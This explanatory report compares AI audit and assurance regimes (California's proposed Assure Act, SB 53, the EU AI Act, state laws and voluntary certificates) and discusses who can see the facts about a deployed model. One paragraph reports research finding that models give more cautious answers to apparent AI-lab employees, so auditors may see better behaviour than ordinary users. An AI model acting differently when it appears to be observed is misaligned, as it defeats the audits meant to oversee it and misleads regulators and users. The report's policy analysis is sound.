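### California's proposed Assure Act

California lawmakers introduced a stricter bill, the Assure Act, on December 7, 2026. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. It would also let state officials stop a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.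 A package that lawmakers introduced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

The bill isn't law, and the legislature could change it substantially. If it passed in this form, auditors could examine a company before it had a finished model to test, which is the main advantage of assuring the organization. Because the bill includes a power to stop training, an auditor's warning could also lead to a halt. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state mostly receives documents after the developer has done its own assessment.

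Auditors who work inside a company might grow too close to its staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, calls a similar proposal by Amodei "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Rotating the auditors would reduce this risk, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

### The regimes compared

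Private certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 belong in the comparison too, since a vendor may hold one where no law applies.

| Regime | What triggers it | What an assessor examines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Putting the model on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | The model, mostly through the provider's own tests and documents | In force |
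| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The product's purpose | The system and the provider's quality system; often a self-assessment | Medical devices: August 2027 at the earliest. Hiring and similar uses: August 2026 originally, with a delay proposed |
| EU AI Act, deployers | Using a high-risk system at work | No routine outside assessment | Same dates as for high-risk systems |
| California, SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No required audit; the state receives reports | In force |
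| New York, RAISE Act | Being a large frontier developer | The state receives incident reports | Due to start January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Being a major frontier developer | The developer's compliance, in an annual independent audit | Signed in July |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Offering to audit AI | The auditor's own fitness; standards for auditing systems and models still to come | Signed in September |
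| White House accord | Signing it | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31 |
| California, Assure Act | Being a major AI company | The company, including its development of models | Introduced December 7 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organization applies | Its management system | Voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | The vendor applies | One agent and some of the vendor's controls | Voluntary |

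The American laws on frontier developers do not cover working products or their use in particular places. Sector regulators cover some of these, such as the FDA for medical devices and California's Department of Motor Vehicles for driverless cars. A vendor that sells an AI agent for customer service may face neither kind of regulation, so a voluntary certificate like AIUC-1 could be the only outside check.

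### Who can see the facts, and who is responsible for them

A duty works best when it falls on someone who can see the relevant facts. The developer has the weights, the training data and its own incident reports, and both the EU and California hold it responsible for much of what they show. An outside auditor depends on the developer for access. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that even a million documents are useless without access to the staff who can explain them.

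Even with access to the model, an auditor may not see the behavior that users see. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models adapt their behavior to the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people presented as employees of AI labs. An auditor who introduces themselves to the model may therefore see slightly better behavior than a pharmacist would, so they should run some tests under an ordinary user's identity.

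After fine-tuning, the software firm knows more about the new model than the developer. Neither the EU's compute test nor SB 53 would make the firm responsible for the model itself. If the product is high-risk, EU law will eventually make the firm responsible for the whole system, which should include the fine-tuned weights. If the product is an ordinary chatbot, the laws on general-purpose and frontier models may not require anyone to test the fine-tuned model.

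The hospital can see things that neither company can, such as how many flags the pharmacists dismiss on a night shift. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. The hospital is therefore the natural party to hold responsible for oversight, but it usually can't tell whether the model behind the checker has changed.

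Suppose the developer updates a model on its own servers, the checker begins to miss a dangerous interaction, and three patients die. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold at 50 deaths, so SB 53 probably doesn't require a report. The software firm may be responsible for the product and the hospital for its pharmacists, but only the developer knew about the update. The EU's rules would at least require the developer to keep its documentation for the software firm up to date, but not to tell the hospital, which isn't its customer.

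The hospital could close this gap with a contract requiring the firm to obtain advance notice of any model update from the developer, pass it on within a day, and keep the old version running until the checker has passed its tests again. A small firm may not be able to get such terms from a large developer. It could instead run a fixed copy of a model with public weights, which would prevent silent updates but leave the firm to maintain the filters and monitoring.
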